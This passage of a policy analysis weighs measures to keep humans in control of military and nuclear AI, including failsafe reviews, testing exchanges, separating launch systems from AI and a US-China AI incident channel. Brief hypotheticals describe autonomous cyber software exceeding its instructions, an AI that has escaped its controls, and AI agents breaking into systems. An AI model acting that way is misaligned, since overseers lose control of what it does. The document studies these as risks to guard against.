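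Her objection would be stronger if the promise were in domestic law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require that companies supplying AI models accept "any lawful use" of them, Liang reports. A political promise to another country does not by itself make a use unlawful. Domestic rules can also require the government to explain its decisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a provision that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days, with reasons, when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. When the Trump administration dropped the word "critical" from its nuclear promise, no rule required it to explain the change to the governments that had heard the earlier version.

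But domestic wording is not always stricter. The autonomous weapons directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, reads this as allowing a person to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. If officials applied that standard to nuclear forces, an officer who switched on a dead hand could claim to have exercised judgement. The promise to keep a human in the loop when executing the president's decision rules out that reading, as does the "positive human actions" standard in the 2025 act.

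Finally, a commitment can prompt public statements from states that have published little about their own procedures. At Lima, China made a public statement about AI and the nuclear decision, whereas its white papers had named only the body in command. Pakistan told the UN that some states had publicly committed to human control over nuclear decisions. It supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, which shows that one government's promise can influence what another says in public. Israel and North Korea have made no such promise.

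### Do commitments constrain states or attract willing ones?

Political scientists have debated the same problem using data on payment restrictions. In 2000 Beth Simmons studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. She found that they were less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not accepted it, and concluded that the legal commitment influenced their behaviour.

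Jana von Stein challenged this conclusion in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She argued that the governments that signed already differed from those that didn't, partly because the Fund encouraged governments to accept the article only when they could comply. Once she allowed for these differences, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that a treaty can attract willing states and also constrain them after they sign. They compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories and still found an effect.

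An invented example shows why it is hard to tell whether a commitment changes behaviour. Suppose there are 100 nuclear-armed states. Eighty would never automate launch, and half of the other 20 would do so if nothing stopped them. Seventy-six states from the first group and 4 from the second sign a commitment to human control. If the commitment has no effect, 2 of the 80 signatories automate, compared with 8 of the 20 states that stayed out. The rates are 2.5 and 40 per cent, which makes the commitment look very effective although it changed nobody's behaviour. If it persuaded one of the two signatories that would have automated to hold back, the rate among signatories would fall to 1.25 per cent. An outsider would struggle to notice that difference even with perfect information.

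Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot reliably observe whether any of them has automated launch. There are also no good matches among them. Britain and North Korea, for example, differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether the 2022 paper has anything to do with Britain having no known dead hand. Simmons's and von Stein's methods therefore cannot settle this question, and the evidence has to come from decisions inside particular governments.

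### What evidence would show a real effect?

The most persuasive evidence would be records showing that a government cancelled or redesigned a programme it wanted because of the promise. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty provides two cases close to this. In 1983, American satellites discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, at a site the treaty did not allow. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. In the United States, the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty so that it could test space-based missile defences more freely, and in 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited. In both countries, the treaty was central to a dispute over expensive work that some in the government wanted. The treaty was also legally binding, and the radar was visible to satellites.

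Smaller changes would also be evidence that a promise of human control had an effect. A defence ministry might rewrite a contract so that analysts can always see the raw sensor data, or keep a shift of analysts that it had planned to cut. But if the ministry decided to keep the analysts before its government made the promise, the promise cannot have caused the decision.

No public example of either kind has emerged. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether Washington or Beijing had done anything to implement the Lima sentence. Section 1638 became law five weeks after the Lima meeting, but Congress had already been working on the defence bill for months. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the campaign group Encode, describes the group's role in drafting the provision. Encode has an interest in claiming credit, but its account suggests that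 the provision came from domestic lobbying. Liang similarly traces the Senate's interest in military AI in 2026 to unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon policy.

The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the commitments have no effect. A government that dropped a secret system because of its promise would probably not announce that it had considered one, and an official who persuaded colleagues to keep a human check might leave only a classified memo. The Senate's draft law would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving military AI. That record could show whether people still catch the software's mistakes, but not why the Pentagon kept those people in place. Drafts of the Pentagon's current nuclear strategy review might show why, if somebody proposed removing a human check and a colleague deleted the proposal, citing the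 2022 promise. However, historians may have to wait decades to read those drafts.

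## Which kinds of agreement would be easier to keep?

The easiest agreements to keep are those that require a government to send a message whose absence its rival would notice, or to do work it has its own reasons to do. Limits on how analysts use software, or on who may order a cyberattack, would restrict governments more, but rivals would rarely be able to detect a breach.

Several of the measures in the table below come from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Their proposals appeared in *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, September 2026). Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says the dialogue has lasted because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

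Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Jiang wants red lines that stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

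| Measure | Temptation to breach | What a rival could observe | Secrets at risk | What it would add | Ease of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of human control | Moderate, through convenient readings | The text, but not the practice | Almost none | A standard for recognising a breach | Easy to sign, hard to apply |
| Parallel failsafe reviews | Low | Whether a summary arrives | Unrepaired faults, if the summary is detailed | A regular search for faults | Easy |
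| Exchanges on testing standards | Low for civilian AI, higher for military AI | Published standards and meetings | Ways to deceive a system | Better tests, but no limits | Easy |
| Notice of major changes to warning systems | Moderate | New satellites and radars, but not new software | When a system is new and unproven | Less chance of misreading a change | Easy for hardware, hard for software |
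| Human authorisation of cyberattacks on nuclear command | Low in calm times, high in war | The intrusion, but not who approved it | Cyber tools and access | A limit that no shared text now contains | Hard |
| Separation of launch systems from AI | Low now, but could grow | Almost nothing from outside | Network layouts | A barrier to automated launch | Moderate, because states want it anyway |
| Channel for AI incidents | Low for test messages, high for embarrassing incidents | Whether messages arrive | Weaknesses in both countries' networks | A way to explain an accident | Easy in calm times, uncertain in a crisis |

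### A shared definition

Jiang's proposal would hold both governments to one meaning, but the experts in his own dialogue have attempted something more modest. Early on, they found that without shared definitions they could not understand each other's views precisely (Brookings, 2025). The American team therefore wrote the definitions in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, and the Chinese team wrote a parallel set. Officials would probably find it even harder to agree on a single text, because they have military secrets to protect and, unlike the experts, would be binding their governments.

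A precise definition could also create loopholes. Suppose both governments agree that an analyst controls a warning if she can see the raw sensor data and reject the software's conclusion. A government that wants speed could put the raw data on a second screen that nobody has time to read. If the agreement then guarantees her 60 seconds, she could spend them waiting to press "confirm" instead of checking the data. Each new clause closes a gap but gives the two sides something else to argue about. The detailed testing rules in the INF Treaty gave Russia such a loophole, if the American account is correct.

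Vague terms cause disputes too. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge failed, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* points out that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". By contrast, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rule on radar sites was precise, and satellites could see the radar near Krasnoyarsk. Precise wording therefore helps most when it refers to something that, unlike intent, a rival can observe. An agreement on human control would be harder to word this way, because rivals can observe few facts about it.

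Governments could get some of the benefit without agreeing on one definition. Each could publish its own, as the experts did, and they could agree on a few arrangements that would clearly be breaches, such as giving a president warnings only from software. They could handle the remaining disputes in a private forum like the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to discuss complaints about their arms control agreements. A definition would also make it easier for a government's own officials to object to a breach.

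### Failsafe reviews

In a failsafe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has urged every nuclear-armed state to carry one out. The United States did so in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Under a parallel arrangement, each government would review its own systems and exchange a short summary with the others. Reviewers looking at AI might check whether test data could reach a live warning computer, as happened in the 1979 false alarm, or whether technicians can update a model without testing it again.

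Cheating would bring little benefit, because a government that skips the review saves some money and effort but may leave a fault in its own arsenal. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier for a state that has little cooperation to lose, if the gain from cheating falls to a tenth, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from about 22 per cent a year to about 2 per cent. An honest review also benefits other countries even if the published summary is misleading, because they too would suffer from an accidental launch.

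The exchange would also survive if one side failed to take part. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend "parallel" work, in which neither government makes its own safety measures conditional on the other's. They interpret the Lima sentence similarly, saying that each side had already chosen the policy for its own reasons and that Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce it.

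The difficulty is deciding what the summary of a review should disclose. A rival would learn almost nothing from a statement that reviewers found no serious problems, but could learn what to attack from a list of faults. A government could instead describe which kinds of failure the reviewers looked for, whether they were independent of the military command, and how many of their recommendations it has carried out. The United States already conducts such reviews, so only the exchange would be new, and it would gain less than countries that have never done one.

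### Testing standards

An exchange on testing standards would oblige states to explain how they judge whether an AI system is safe to use. The State Department study by Wehsener and colleagues set out options for nuclear command, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds a practical argument for starting with standards. Much of the technology comes from private companies, so its testing practices are already partly public, and governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes.

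Perry World House also doubts the common view that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement written now would cover systems that will take years to reach their final form. This argument is more convincing for warning systems, which take a long time to procure, than for software that operators can update overnight.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that American and Chinese specialists compare methods for testing models before release. The risks they list include hallucinations, faulty code and mistaken recommendations that could damage critical infrastructure. They have commercial models in mind, but a method for measuring how often a model invents details could also be useful in a warning centre.

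Governments may be tempted to discuss civilian models openly and leave out military ones. They may also have less to exchange than they admit. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where AI belongs in nuclear command, or for comparing it with changes that do not use AI. The federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* therefore proposes an American framework that would address automation bias, hallucinations and exploitable software flaws. If the Pentagon adopted such a framework, it would have something to show China. Until then, an exchange would mostly cover principles and civilian practice, which would make it easy to keep but limit what it adds.

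### Notice of changes to warning systems

States could adapt the idea of launch notices by telling their rivals when they deploy a new type of sensor, or when software takes over a step that people had performed. No government is known to have formally proposed this. Resolution 80/23 comes closest, since it asks states to report voluntarily on how they put human control into practice.

The 1971 American-Soviet agreement that required notice of some missile launches is also a partial precedent. It committed each side to tell the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The precedent is only partial because that duty concerns events, while the new one would concern the design of the system.

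If states agreed to declare major changes to their warning systems, a rival would probably notice an undeclared satellite or radar, but not undeclared software. The parties would also have to decide which software updates count as "major", because a warning centre may update its programs often. Whether an update removes a human check would be a better test than its size, but only insiders could apply it.

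Advance notice of a change would reveal when a system was new and its operators inexperienced, which is when an enemy might most want to deceive it. A yearly report on changes already made would be safer, though it would do less to prevent a misunderstanding during a change. Governments could start by reporting hardware changes, since this would confirm what others can already see.

### Human authorisation of cyberattacks on nuclear command

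Sisson's rule covers a danger that the existing human control commitments do not. A state could keep humans in charge of its own missiles while its software attacked a rival's warning network. The victim might think the attack was meant to blind it before a nuclear strike. As Sisson explains, an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered. Su and colleagues note that AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons could also give less advanced states, including some without nuclear weapons, ways to disrupt a rival's forces. A rule between Washington and Beijing would not bind those states.

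In calm times, a government has little reason to let software decide whether to attack a nuclear command network, because leaders want to make that decision themselves. In a war, they would be much more tempted to delegate it. Nuclear command networks are partly cut off from the outside, so a program planted inside one might lose contact with its operators. The operators could instruct it in advance to attack under certain conditions, then claim that a human had authorised the attack months earlier. To prevent this, an agreement would have to require a new human decision for each attack.

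Even a clear rule would be hard to check. Investigators might trace an intrusion to a country, but the victim's computers would not record whether an officer had approved it or an AI had started it on its own. To prove that an officer had approved the intrusion, the accused government might have to disclose how it had broken in.

A complete ban on intrusions into nuclear command would be simpler, because any intrusion would break it. But intelligence agencies want to know what their rivals' command systems are doing, and an intrusion for spying can look the same as preparation for an attack. Governments are therefore less likely to accept a complete ban than Sisson's rule.

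Jiang warns that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might see that response as an attack. A rule to prevent this would need to let the software disconnect intruders from the network it defends, but leave any action on foreign computers to a person. Governments would have a reason to enforce this rule at home, because none wants its software to start a nuclear crisis. But they would have to rely on it without good evidence that others were keeping it.

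### Separating launch systems from AI

This measure would forbid any electronic link between computers running AI and the equipment that composes, transmits or carries out launch orders. A person would have to read the information on one machine and enter it on another. The Arms Control Association's call for talks on automated "firebreaks" is the closest published proposal.

States already want to isolate launch equipment, because any connection gives hackers another way in. They could keep much of a promise to separate AI from that equipment for their own protection, whatever their rivals did. The temptation to break the promise would grow as they replaced old equipment with digital networks. AI could, for example, help to route orders around damaged links during an attack, and strict separation would rule that out. An exemption for message routing would preserve the benefit but put AI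 back on the path that launch orders take.

Outsiders could learn whether AI software was linked to launch equipment only from an insider or through inspections, which have limits. But some designs would be slow to reverse. A state that built its launch equipment to accept only codes entered by hand would need time to redesign it and retrain its crews, which would make it harder to automate launches suddenly in a crisis. The person entering the code could still be following the software's advice, though.

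### The incident channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to create only one of the seven measures, the incident channel. Their earlier talks went badly. At the Geneva meeting in May 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

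Interest revived in spring 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in software. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

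In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that as of 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

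After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would extend far beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and nobody has defined "major". The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Unlike after Lima, the two governments have not published a shared sentence, so Bessent's statement is weak evidence of a new commitment.

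The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. A channel fits that position better than a limit because it does not restrict what either country builds.

Much depends on what the two sides report. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel would likely be used when an AI agent breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. He says both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, an official might learn of an accident from the country it had harmed. Sisson wants both leaders to be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command. The channel announced so far appears to be for AI incidents in general, whereas Jiang proposed a dedicated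 military hotline. If civilian officials staff the channel, they will need a fast link to military commanders.

A government is tempted to stay silent about an accident that the other side may never discover, because reporting it can expose a weak network, a secret program or a company's negligence. Each side can more easily check whether the other is ready to communicate, because it will notice a missed test message at once.

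Critics say a hotline is useless if nobody answers it in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites February 2023, when Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. She argues that Chinese officers will not speak to their American counterparts until the top leadership decides how to respond, which can take days. If a warning network were under attack, leaders might have only minutes to act.

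Some messages, however, do not need an answer. The automated notice that Russia sent before firing the Oreshnik could reassure American officers without a conversation. A country whose AI had escaped its controls could likewise send a standard message that identified the program and explained how to shut it down. The sender would need authority to send it without waiting for the leadership, and Freeman says Chinese officers lack that authority.

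A channel that people expect to work can do harm if it fails. Suppose a government finds an intruder in its warning network and thinks there is an even chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects a rival to report 80 per cent of accidents in time, and to falsely claim an accident after 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. If no message arrives, the government raises its estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 50 to 80 per cent. But if the rival's bureaucracy is so slow that it reports only 20 per cent of accidents in time, silence is equally likely after an accident or a deliberate attack, and the estimate should have stayed at 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why both sides need to learn how the channel performs before they rely on it. Frequent tests, including some at night and without warning, would give them a realistic idea of how long a reply takes.

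### Two, three or five parties

A two-party format suits measures that impose no limits. If Beijing reports an escaped AI agent, Washington benefits whatever Moscow does. The United States and China already have a dialogue, and their experts could discuss nuclear matters in a small group. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) has proposed moving discussions of AI in nuclear operations to the working level. The right officials would have to attend. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, The Straits Times reports, while Washington divides the subject among several agencies.

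Limits on conduct are harder to keep between only two of the three largest nuclear powers. The United States might not want to give up AI-assisted message routing in an agreement with China if Russia could still use it. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of superpower arms control can be adapted for three nuclear peers. The dialogue on nuclear risks announced in Shenzhen would bring all three together, but the most reluctant government would probably set the terms. Russia already objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international texts. Each country would also have to share information with two rivals instead of one.

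A five-power format would add Britain and France, which have already made the broadest promise. It would suit agreements on definitions and testing standards, which require the parties to exchange few secrets. In 2015 the five published a joint glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. Their experts can also keep talking during a crisis. The Future of Life Institute (2025) supported a dialogue among specialists from all five countries that ran from January 2022 to December 2024, during the war in Ukraine, although the participants did not have to commit their governments to anything.

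More parties also mean more possible disputes. Suppose each pair of rivals has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of a false accusation. With three rivals there are three pairs, and the chance of at least one false accusation is about 14 per cent. Five powers form ten pairs, or seven if the United States, Britain and France never accuse each other. Even with seven pairs, the chance rises to about 30 per cent. A five-power agreement would therefore need a way to settle one complaint without the whole agreement collapsing.

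None of these formats includes India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. India and Pakistan could add AI incidents to the notices they already exchange. North Korea does not take part in any comparable exchange.
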